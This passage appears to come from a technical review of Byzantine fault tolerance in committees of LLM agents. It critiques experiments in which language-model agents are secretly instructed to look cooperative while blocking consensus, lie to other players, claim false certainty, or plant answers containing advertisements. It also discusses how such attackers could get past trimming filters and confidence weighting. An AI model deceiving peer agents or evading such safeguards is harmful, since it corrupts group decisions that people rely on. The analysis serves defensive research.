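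For the seven agents with f = 2, the overlap rule requires a quorum of at least five. Only five agents are sure to be honest, so u has to be 0, as it does in any team of the minimum classical size. If both Byzantine agents stay silent, a single honest agent that wrongly rejects a valid action can block it. If both approve an invalid action, three mistaken honest agents are enough to pass it.

He and Yu work through two imaginary committees of seven, both with f = 1:

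| Committee | e | u | To stop invalid actions | For overlap | To pass valid actions | Workable quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | At least 7 | At least 5 | At most 4 | None |
| Three model families, varied prompts and sources | 2 | 1 | At least 4 | At least 5 | At most 5 | 5 |

The values of e and u are invented to show the calculation. The paper is theoretical and does not measure either number for a real committee.

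He and Yu prove that counting votes cannot by itself guarantee that an action is valid. A valid and an invalid action could receive the same signed votes, and a rule based only on votes must treat them alike. Further assurance has to come from something else, such as a program that checks the action, independent evidence, or a justified limit on e. They also prove that if a shared cause makes enough copies of a model approve an invalid action, the risk of passing it is at least as high as the probability of that cause. Adding copies does not lower this minimum risk.

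### What it would take to estimate e and u

To measure how often honest agents err together, an operator would need a large set of valid and invalid proposed actions with reliable labels. The whole committee would have to judge each action, because testing agents separately does not show how often they fail together. The operator would then count the honest agents that approved each invalid action and those that did not approve each valid one, and use cautious upper estimates of these counts rather than averages.

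The estimate may depend heavily on how rare a failure the operator will accept. If seven honest agents share the cause from the earlier example and err only by approving invalid actions, more than one of them errs in 4.2% of cases, so at δ = 5%, e is only 1. At δ = 1%, the operator can no longer ignore the 4% of cases in which all seven err, so e rises to 7 and no quorum drawn from the seven agents can be safe.

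Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one case in a thousand, an operator needs about 3,000 independent test cases with no failures. He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

Even a good estimate holds only for cases like those tested. An attacker who can choose what the committee sees will look for the unusual cases on which its members fail together. He and Yu suggest that estimates should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, information source or tool changes. Operators who rent models from a provider may not know when a model changes.

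### Mixing models, prompts and sources

Building a team from agents that differ may not prevent shared errors. Software engineers tried the same remedy long before LLMs, by having separate teams write versions of the same program. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such independently written programs still failed on the same inputs.

Mixing different language models appears to reduce shared errors, but only modestly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how alike 38 models were by testing how well their answers to open-ended prompts compressed together, after controlling for length and character frequencies. Models whose answers shared less structure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

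Tieman and Markou then took the 200 most varied of the 501,942 possible groups of five. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups of equally accurate models. Requiring four matching votes instead of three made the varied groups answer fewer questions, and they were no more accurate than other groups that answered equally often. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because today's models offer little diversity.

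Picking models from different companies is a cruder way to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

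Their formula explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose both models are wrong on 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the partner from the other family is wrong on 25%, however, that share rises to 9.5%, so a slightly less accurate partner can cancel most of the benefit of using a different family. In Li and Hai's data, after they adjusted for ability and task, models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than others on the items that should have been rejected.

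The most favourable result for mixing comes from the prototype in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*. Agents with different models and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, reviewed proposed changes to computer systems and approved 0.3% of the unsafe ones. A single agent that checked its own proposal approved 18.5%, and a group running on one model approved 21.0%. Without specialised roles, the mixed group approved 14.8%, which suggests that varied prompts matter as well as varied models.

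These figures probably overstate the effect of diversity alone. The one-model group ran on a small, fast model, while the mixed group also included two leading models, so the groups differed in ability too. The mixed group could also use vetoes from specialists. He and Yu generated the cases from templates and set the rules for what counted as safe. When they simulated agents whose errors were fully correlated, unsafe approvals in the mixed system rose to 8.4%.

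None of this helps much if every agent relies on the same false information, such as the release team's outdated tests. He and Yu acknowledge that a shared source can outweigh any benefit from using different models. Their protocol sends every agent the same package of evidence to ensure that all the signatures refer to the same thing, so a false document in that package reaches the whole committee.

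## Experiments on agreeing on a number with faulty agents present

In March 2026, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether honest agents could agree on a number while a faulty agent tried to stop them. The group could settle on any number that an honest member had started with, so the test did not need to measure accuracy, and shared errors did no harm.

Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification. Before choosing its next number, it reads the previous round's numbers, shortened versions of the justifications and its own private notes. Every agent then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents, including the faulty ones, vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The honest agents succeed only if they all hold the same number when the game stops and one of them started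 with it. No number earns anyone more than another, so the honest agents have nothing to bargain over.

### The game without faulty agents

Berdoz and colleagues first ran the game 600 times with honest agents only, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. The agents used Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid consensus, and most of the failures were timeouts.

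| Fault-free runs | Share ending in valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, other prompt | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

(The number of runs doesn't quite add up. Three group sizes, two models and two prompts make 12 settings, and 25 runs of each would be 300 runs instead of 600.)

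The larger model was much better at the game, and the drop in performance from groups of 4 to groups of 16 was modest by comparison. The most surprising result is that warning agents about a possible traitor made the larger model do 16 percentage points worse and roughly doubled the time that groups took to agree, even though no agent was faulty in any of these runs.

Berdoz and colleagues describe the prompt without the warning as omitting any reference to Byzantine agents, but the version in their appendix says that there are none, that everyone is honest and that the agents should trust each other. The 16-point gap is therefore between a prompt that warns the agents and one that reassures them. A neutral prompt might have scored anywhere between the two, or outside that range, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from suspicion.

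### Eight honest agents and up to four faulty ones

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B. Each faulty agent was a language model with secret instructions to appear cooperative while keeping the honest agents from agreeing. It could change its number and arguments from round to round.

A single faulty agent made the success rate collapse. Berdoz and colleagues plot the rates for each setting but don't give exact numbers. They report that invalid consensus was rare and that most failures were timeouts. In some settings every run timed out. They conclude that faulty agents mainly kept the group from reaching agreement, which is a failure of liveness, and seldom steered it to a bad value.

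The task itself was not the obstacle. Faulty agents in this game cannot equivocate, so every honest agent receives the same list of numbers. Suppose a designer had given all of them one fixed rule: in the first round send your starting number, then adopt the number from the first agent on the list that sent one. The honest agents would always agree after one round, whatever the faulty ones did. If the faulty agents' places on the list were random, the number would also be an honest agent's starting value in at least 8 of 9 games with one faulty agent and 8 of 12 with four. (No rule can guarantee an honest starting value here, because there are 51 possible numbers and so few agents.)

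The voting rule made success harder in some settings but not in others. The table assumes that no faulty agent ever votes to stop.

| Faulty agents | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who may hold out | Meets n ≥ 3f + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 | No |

The eight honest agents need six votes to stop the game whether there is one faulty agent or none, so the threshold cannot explain the collapse. With three or four faulty agents, one honest agent that withholds its vote can keep the game running until it times out, even if all eight honest agents have held the same number for 40 rounds. Berdoz and colleagues count every timeout as no consensus, so their results mix groups that never converged with groups that converged but did not stop.

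The prompt that warns of Byzantine agents also gave honest agents a reason to hesitate. One of its rules is that "ALL agents must propose the SAME value" to win, although the winning condition further down covers only the honest ones. An honest agent that took the rule literally would wait for a faulty agent to agree, which the faulty agent had been instructed never to do.

Because these agents cannot equivocate, the ordinary limit here is n ≥ 2f + 1, so twelve agents could tolerate five faulty ones. The last row, with four faulty agents among twelve, is within this limit, though just outside the classical one, which requires thirteen agents to tolerate four faulty ones. The number of faulty agents therefore doesn't account for failures in that row any more than in the others.

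The finding that failures are mostly timeouts may depend on what Berdoz and colleagues told the faulty agents. A faulty agent wins if the game times out, but also if it stops while the honest agents hold different numbers. If all four faulty agents voted to stop, only four of the eight honest agents would have to join them for the game to end too early. But Berdoz and colleagues advised the faulty agents that voting "continue" was usually best, and that they should vote "stop" only once the honest agents had agreed. Faulty agents that followed this advice could cause delays but hardly any premature endings. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one Byzantine strategy.

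### Fifteen small agents and a trimming filter

In June 2026, Anand and Pappas used a version of the game that removes the problem with voting. Their agents play for a fixed number of rounds and succeed if all the honest agents hold the same number at the end, whatever that number is. The agents send numbers without justifications and see only the previous round's proposals, so they cannot notice, for example, that a peer has proposed 49 in every round.

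The 15 honest agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, which is much smaller than either Qwen model. Anand and Pappas added a growing number of faulty agents, told some to push for high numbers and others for low ones, and explained that the aim was to split the honest agents into disagreeing groups. With 15 honest agents, the classical limit allows up to seven faulty ones, since the total would be 22 = 3 × 7 + 1.

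Success fell steadily as the number of faulty agents rose, and groups often failed well below the theorem's limit. Anand and Pappas note that this does not contradict the theorem, because a language model told to "move your value toward the bulk" of the proposals is not running a suitable algorithm.

They then applied the trimming filter, which removes the f highest and f lowest proposals before an honest agent sees the list. The success rate rose to about 100%. The table gives the results at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

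| Temperature | No faulty agents, no filter | Two faulty, no filter | Two faulty, filter | Four faulty, no filter | Four faulty, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten trials per setting are too few to make any single result reliable. With two faulty agents, no filter and a temperature of 0.5, the success rate was 10% in this set of runs and 30% in another. In a comparison of game lengths, it was 40% with 10 rounds, 70% with 20 and 20% with 30. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 72%. The main comparison used 30 trials per setting. The overall pattern is much more reliable than the individual results. With six faulty agents and no filter, the honest agents failed in all 30 trials across the three game lengths, so longer games did not help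 them.

The filter suited this attack almost perfectly. Suppose two of the four faulty agents propose numbers near 50 and the other two propose numbers near 0. An honest agent considers 19 proposals, and the filter removes the four highest and the four lowest. This removes all four false proposals and two honest ones from each end, leaving eleven proposals, all honest.

The filter kept working with more than seven faulty agents, beyond the limit of the classical guarantee. This was because the faulty agents did not know about the filter and aimed for the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas note that a smarter adversary could get past it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

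The classical method averages the numbers left by the filter, so a faulty agent's number inside the honest range would do little harm. Its guarantee depends on this averaging, but here a language model replaces it and may choose any number. Dhayalkar shows that if agents can choose numbers up to δ outside the range of the values they see, the gap between the highest and lowest agents may grow by as much as 2δ in a round, whereas averaging can never widen it. In his measurements, small models did choose numbers outside that range. The near-perfect results with the filter therefore come from one model facing one attack, and no theorem extends them to other models or attacks.

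In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to disrupt a similar number game through its messages as well as its numbers. This model usually did more damage than models that were only instructed to disrupt the game. A trimming filter reduced the damage, but much of it remained, even though the attacker had never been trained against the filter.

### The wrong f and a network with missing links

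An operator rarely knows how many agents are faulty, so Anand and Pappas tested the filter with only two or four faulty agents. They still removed six proposals from each end, the setting that had also helped without faulty agents. The honest agents agreed in all 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 without the filter. The filter removed many honest proposals, but the ones it kept were close together.

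These runs test only the mistake of expecting too many faulty agents. Expecting too few is probably worse. If the filter trims one proposal from each end and two faulty agents propose high numbers, one of those numbers gets through to every agent in every round. Anand and Pappas did not report results for that case, so their experiment supports choosing a generous f but does not show what happens when f is too low.

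Anand and Pappas also tested a network with some links missing. Trimming can work in such a network only if groups of agents cannot become isolated from each other. For every division of the agents into a left group, a right group, a middle group that may be empty, and at most f suspects, either some agent on the left must have incoming links from at least f + 1 agents on the right or in the middle, or some agent on the right must have that many from the left or the middle. That agent's filter can discard f outside values at one end of the list, but at least one still gets through. Anand and Pappas checked every possible division by computer and found that their network meets the condition for up to four faulty agents but not for five.

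The honest agents usually agreed with up to four faulty agents present and did worse with more. This time the filter made little difference because the honest agents were already doing well without it. Anand and Pappas suggest that the network's many links already made it robust, so the filter had little to add. That explanation is hard to accept because a fully linked network has even more links, and the filter helped most there. Perhaps the small model performs better with a shorter list of numbers, which either a filter or a sparser network provides. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

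### How agents respond to a defector

In both number games, the honest agents had instructions to cooperate. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) instead gave each agent the sole aim of maximising its own score. The game was a four-player Stag Hunt, in which each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose the hare get 3 and those who chose the stag get nothing. Before choosing, each player sends the whole group a one-word message, which is not binding.

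The players ran on larger models than those in the number games. The first set of four was Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and later sets included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each game lasted five rounds, and each condition had 20 games. The faulty player was a fixed script that lied every round by sending "stag" and hunting the hare. It did not equivocate, since everyone saw the same word and the same choice.

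When one of the four players lies and never chooses the stag, full cooperation is impossible, so the 0% rate that El Mir and colleagues report follows from the rules. The other players' choices after they saw the lie are more informative.

| Share of the other players choosing the stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defector | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
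| One defector | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two defectors | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One player defecting half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

El Mir and colleagues write that about half of the other players kept cooperating after detecting the betrayal. Their 50% is an average over all five rounds, including the first, before any betrayal had occurred. The average over the last four rounds is 38%.

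A player who expects the defector to keep defecting does better with the hare, which earns 3 points, than with the stag, which earns nothing. If all three honest players switched to the hare, they would also agree with each other. The mixed choices in the table are therefore an avoidable failure of agreement among the honest players.

In the first set, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to the hare for good in every game they played honestly, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, and the others earned 0.45. In one game, after four rounds of losses, Qwen identified the player who kept hunting the hare, but then reasoned that the friendly words "might indicate a growing trust among the players" and chose the stag again.

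El Mir and colleagues treat these responses as two stable types of behaviour, but the two models added in later sets fit them less neatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently in all 17 of its four-player games but in only 8 of its 14 six-player games. GPT-4o switched in all 27 of its four-player games and in 5 of its 16 six-player games. In 12 of the 27, it had chosen the hare from the first round, before any betrayal. In one of these games, it interpreted differences in how the other players capitalised "stag" as a possible sign of uncertainty.

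The player that defected at random earned 2.64 points per round, while the honest players earned 2.37. El Mir and colleagues describe this as an 11% premium, but the margin of error on each figure is at least 0.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Telling agents what they cannot see

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a defector in which they hid some of the words from the players. They told the players about the restriction in only one of the two versions.

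| Words a player could see | Rounds with full cooperation, players told | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only those of a central player, who saw everyone's | 0% | 80% |

Players who did not know that words were missing cooperated almost perfectly, so the missing words themselves did little harm. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses when agents start to reason about hidden players.

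Their prompts differed in more than the disclosure, which makes that conclusion less certain. The version that disclosed the restriction also told players to consider what unseen players might have said, and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version left out this question and the number of players, and removed hidden players' past choices from the history. Such changes can matter a lot, since full cooperation differed by 30 points in the first row, where neither version hid anyone's words. Suspicion probably explains part of the collapse in the other rows, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the hint that cooperating might be unsafe. The warning in the number game of Berdoz and colleagues raises the same doubt.

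El Mir and colleagues also combined the two problems by putting a defector into the network with a central player. The honest players chose the stag 13% of the time when the defector was in the centre and 28% of the time when it was at the edge. In the same network with no defector, the rate was 24%. El Mir and colleagues say that the two weaknesses multiply each other, but a defector at the edge seems to have made no difference, because the players had already mostly given up on the stag.

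### What is known about stronger models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have repeated either number game with one of the most capable models available. The low success rates come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The increase from 15.8% to 67.4% between the two Qwen models suggests that larger models would do better without faulty agents. It is unclear how much better they would do with a faulty agent present, especially since that agent would presumably run on a stronger model too.

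Swarms, a software framework for building groups of agents, provides example code for the game of Berdoz and colleagues, with GPT-5.4 as the default model, but gives no results. The code would need changes before its results meant much. It prints names such as "Honest-1" and "Byzantine-1" beside the proposals, so an honest agent can easily identify the faulty ones. It also runs the agents one after another and shows each one the numbers that earlier agents have just chosen. This gives the faulty agents, who always go last, an advantage they did not have in the original game.

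The closest evidence on frontier models comes from Gao's staffing experiments with GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models. In some of them, he had a member leave the group during the discussion, which looks to the others like a crash fault. He counted a run as a success if the group's decision was accurate and the remaining members nearly agreed.

| Change in the group | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 43 of 48 |
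| A member restarts, others told | 41 of 48 |
| A member restarts, others not told | 38 of 48 |
| A member who gave explanations leaves, others not told | 41 of 48 |
| A member who gave explanations leaves, others told | 32 of 48 |
| A member who sent only numbers leaves, others not told | 20 of 48 |
| A member who sent only numbers leaves, others told | 14 of 48 |

Losing a member did these groups little harm if that member had explained what it knew and left without notice. If it had sent only numbers, the others often could not recover its private fact. Announced departures were associated with fewer successes in both cases, but announced restarts were not. Gao ran each combination of model, problem and condition only once. The agents also had no instructions to agree, and none of them was trying to prevent agreement.

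## Experiments on agreeing on a correct answer

In the number games, a proposal of 37 was no better or worse than a proposal of 12. When a question has a right answer, an agent can work through a proposed answer and judge it regardless of how many others support it. Several protocols for LLM agents rely on this, and one protocol's designers report success with six of seven agents faulty.

### Weighting answers by confidence

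*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol called CP-WBFT (confidence-probe weighted Byzantine fault tolerance). Every agent answers the same question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. If an agent has a neighbour with a higher score, it adopts that neighbour's answer. A central aggregator then averages the confidence behind each remaining answer and outputs the answer with the highest average. The number of agents supporting an answer matters only in a tie, so an answer held by one agent at 0.95 beats an answer held by six at 0.90.

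In the simpler method of scoring, the model writes its confidence along with its answer. In the other, software averages the model's internal activations at one middle layer over the whole answer, compresses them to 256 numbers and passes them to a small classifier, usually a logistic regression. Zheng and colleagues trained these classifiers on answers already marked right or wrong. On new answers, the best classifiers were correct about 85% of the time for maths problems and 93% to 95% for safety questions.

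Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, one honest and six that they call Byzantine. The table gives results for fully linked groups on grade-school maths (GSM8K), judging which questions are safe to answer (XSTest) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). "Start" is the average share of the seven agents that were right before any exchange, and "output" is the share of questions on which the group's final answer was right.

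| Task | Stated confidence: start | Output | Internal activations: start | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70% | 90% | 14% | 100% |
| XSTest | 26% | 30% | 14% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 41% | 50% | 14% | 100% |

Zheng and colleagues stress that six out of seven, or 86%, far exceeds the classical limit of one third. They also report perfect output from the activation version with 14 "Byzantine" agents out of 15.

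### Who the six faulty agents were

In the runs with stated confidence, the honest agent used GPT-4o mini and the six others used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The six received the same prompts as the honest agent, tried to answer correctly, reported their confidence as asked and adopted better-rated answers. By the classical definition, they were also honest, but more error-prone.

The other six agents were also right quite often. The group's initial accuracy of 70% means that, on average, 4.9 of the seven answers were correct. Even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the other six were right 65% of the time, so on most of the maths problems the group had far fewer than six wrong answers to overcome.

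The same difficulty affects an earlier comparison in the paper, from which Zheng and colleagues conclude that LLM agents tolerate two to three times as many faults as traditional ones. They gave the traditional agents fixed answers, and the faulty ones were always wrong, but the "malicious" LLM agents in a fully linked group were right on at least 57% of the maths problems.

The runs with internal activations are a harder test because only one seventh of the initial answers were right, so the six faulty agents were wrong every time. But Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, which they picked because the stronger model tends to get them right and the weaker one wrong. The six faulty agents also ran on the same model with the same random seed and almost no randomness, so they probably all gave the same wrong answer. In effect, the protocol had to choose the better of two answers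 ten times, and it made no mistakes. That is a good result for the classifier, but a classifier with 85% accuracy would be unlikely to avoid mistakes over hundreds of questions.

This version also requires reading the faulty agents' internal activations, which is easy when one experimenter runs all seven models. But a Byzantine agent on somebody else's computer could send activations copied from a different answer, or run a different model altogether. Ju and colleagues faced a simpler form of this problem when they adapted CP-WBFT for their own tests. An agent that states its own confidence can report any number, so they had software compute confidence from the model's word probabilities.

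The perfect scores are due more to the aggregator than to the agents. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, the aggregator's output was right on all ten maths problems, but on average only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer.

### Why the theorem still stands

The one-third limit applies to the worst possible behaviour by faulty agents, but Zheng and colleagues tested only one mild behaviour. A protocol that tolerates six weak models may still fail against a single agent that reports a confidence of 1.0 for a false answer.

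When six of the seven agents are faulty, agreement is trivial because there is only one honest agent. That agent can also satisfy validity by ignoring the others, and in the runs with internal activations it would have answered all ten questions correctly by doing so. The theorem rules out a protocol that also works when three, four or five of the seven are faulty and the honest agents have to agree with each other. CP-WBFT avoids that problem by leaving the final decision to an aggregator that no agent can corrupt.

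The agents can also check an answer for themselves, whereas a lieutenant in Lamport's problem cannot tell from the order "retreat" whether the commander really sent it. For example, one of the ten maths problems asks how many geckos Brandon sold in two years if he sold 86 last year and twice as many the year before. Any agent can add 86 and 172 and reject every answer except 258, even if six others give a different number. As with external validity, one honest agent with the right answer can then be enough for the group to agree on it, provided that the others can check it.

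### Letting the recipient do the scoring

Lee and colleagues object to CP-WBFT because it lets senders influence how much weight their own answers get. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent scores the answers it receives:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer, without a score, to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer that it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently before it judges.
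4. It looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
5. It reads the question again, together with its own answer and the surviving ones with their scores, and either keeps its answer or revises it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments. F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that an agent should withstand. Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It discards the three answers with the lowest scores and keeps the one that scored 0.7, even though that is below the score of its own answer.

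The method requires many model calls. Each agent makes one at the start and two per round, and seven agents need 91 to answer one question.

SAC also needs a network with enough links to be (F + 1)-robust. Trimming at both ends may require more robustness, because each agent can discard up to 2F answers, compared with at most F in SAC. Seven fully linked agents are 4-robust, which allows F = 3.

Under this condition, Lee and colleagues prove that any answer that survives a reliable agent's filter has a score at least as high as the worst-scored answer from a reliable agent. At most F neighbours are Byzantine, so if all their answers score below every reliable one, the filter has room to discard them all. (The proof does not quite work for weak agents. One that gives its own answer 0.2 discards only answers below 0.2, so a Byzantine answer at 0.3 survives even if every reliable answer scores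 0.9.)

The guarantee concerns scores, and a high-scoring answer can still be wrong. In a fully connected network of four reliable and three Byzantine agents, each reliable agent might score the other three reliable answers below its own if the Byzantine answers look convincing. It would then discard those three and keep only the Byzantine ones. No reliable agent would use another's answer, even though the network satisfies the robustness condition. Lee and colleagues claim that the reliable agents stay connected after filtering, but that requires both the robustness condition and agents that can recognise a good answer.

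### One adversary that claims to be certain

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the stated-confidence version of CP-WBFT, usually using their mix of four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. For each question, the adversary sent a weak model's answer to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents in fully linked groups, before and after the exchange.

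| Questions | Stronger and weaker model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on common sense | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 from the MATH set | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 (three adversaries) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no weaker model | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

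These averages include the adversaries, so if the adversaries were always wrong, the average could be at most 86% with one adversary and 57% with three.

CP-WBFT collapsed on the commonsense questions because no honest agent can claim a confidence above 1.0, so the honest agents adopted the adversary's answer. Both strong and weak agents were then right on about 17% of the questions, and they seem to have agreed almost perfectly on answers to the wrong questions.

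This test was much harder for CP-WBFT than for SAC. SAC agents never see the claimed confidence, so that half of the attack cannot affect them. The other half, an answer to a different question, is easy to detect because it usually looks wrong to anyone who tries the problem. A plausible solution with one subtle mistake would test the scoring properly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one adversarial behaviour.

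SAC protected the strong models but rarely improved them. On the commonsense questions, the GPT-5 agents went from 83% to 82% and the GPT-4o agents from 77% to 80%. On HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem before they exchanged anything, but were right on only 93% after six rounds. The small Qwen models benefited on MATH-500, where the stronger ones rose from 68% to 72% and the weaker ones from 42% to 55%. Listening to agents that may be lying is risky, and it seems to help only agents that have something to learn from the others.

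### When the scorer makes the same mistake

An agent that solves the problem before scoring will mostly give high scores to answers that match its own. If it makes the same mistake when scoring as when answering, it rates its own wrong answer highly and another agent's right answer poorly. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong, however reliable its neighbours are.

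Errors that several agents share make this worse. Suppose the four strong agents, which all run on one model, make the same mistake, while the two weak agents get the answer right and the adversary sends nonsense. Each strong agent scores its own answer and the other strong agents' answers 0.9, the two right answers 0.1 and the nonsense 0. With F = 3, the filter works as intended and discards the three lowest-scoring answers, which are the nonsense and both right answers. Each strong agent then reviews its mistake alongside three copies of it.

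How likely this is depends on the question. A model can often catch an algebra mistake by solving the problem another way. But one of the 30 commonsense questions asks whether there is a third season of the television series *Wrecked*. An agent can only answer this from memory, and it has to rely on the same memory to score another agent's answer.

### Several evaluators and no leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, by Jo and Park, describes DecentLLMs, a system that divides the work between two groups of agents. *Workers* answer the user's question independently, and *evaluators* score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or its own logic. The evaluators then send each other their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation. All honest evaluators therefore have the same table of scores, apply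 the same formula to it and return the same answer to the user. Unlike SAC, which leaves each agent with its own final answer, DecentLLMs uses ordinary software to secure agreement among honest evaluators.

The formula for combining scores has to limit the effect of dishonest ones. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, in *RoPoLL*, show that if a panel of LLM judges simply pools its scores, one corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. On a scale that stops at 100, however, one evaluator out of nine can move an average by at most 11 points. DecentLLMs uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. Jo and Park assume synchronous rounds, signed messages and an honest majority in both groups.

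The published scores cover one question, for which eight honest evaluators and one dishonest one judged the answers. The dishonest evaluator gave 100 to an answer that a faulty worker had planted and 0 to all the others. The table shows five of the ten answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Range of honest scores | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 7 | Yes | 66–100 | 88.2 |
| Worker 8 | No | 49–100 | 83.0 |
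| Worker 2 | Yes | 60–100 | 80.4 |
| Worker 3 | Yes | 19–100 | 55.6 |
| Worker 9 (planted) | No | 0–39 | 28.5 |

The system chose a correct answer and easily rejected the planted one, which contained an advertisement and altered numbers. The honest evaluators were worse at telling correct answers from ordinary wrong ones. Two of them gave Worker 8's wrong answer full marks, and it ranked above two correct answers. Jo and Park acknowledge that the scoring needs to be more reliable.

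They then added more dishonest evaluators to the eight honest ones. The right answer won with up to six dishonest evaluators, but with seven the planted answer won, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators were still honest. Jo and Park's formal assumption allows only six, so this does not contradict their claim, but it shows that a bare honest majority is not enough. The theory of the geometric median limits how far dishonest scores can shift the result, but it does not guarantee that the best answer still ranks first.

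The ordinary median of the total scores would apparently have withstood the false scores. If the honest evaluators' scores stayed the same as in the table, seven false zeros would lower Worker 7's median only to the lowest honest score, 66, and seven false 100s would raise the planted answer's median only to the highest honest score, 39. The geometric median probably did worse because the seven dishonest evaluators all pulled it in exactly the same direction, while the honest ones disagreed about which criteria an answer had failed, so their effects partly cancelled out.

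DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro correctly. Jo and Park give scores of 64 for a system in which a leader's answer needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one in which it needs a majority, but they did not run either system. They assumed that the leader always has the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. A typical leader would do better than that in some rounds and worse in others. The evaluators used much stronger models than the workers did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so asking an evaluator directly might have given better results. Jo and Park do not make that comparison.

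### What a faulty leader costs

One of the systems that Jo and Park criticise comes from *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The model that receives the user's question becomes the leader and sends its answer to the others. Each of them writes its own answer and supports the leader's unless its own is better. If the supporters hold more than two thirds of the voting weight, the leader circulates proof of the vote, collects a second round of confirmations and records the answer on a blockchain.

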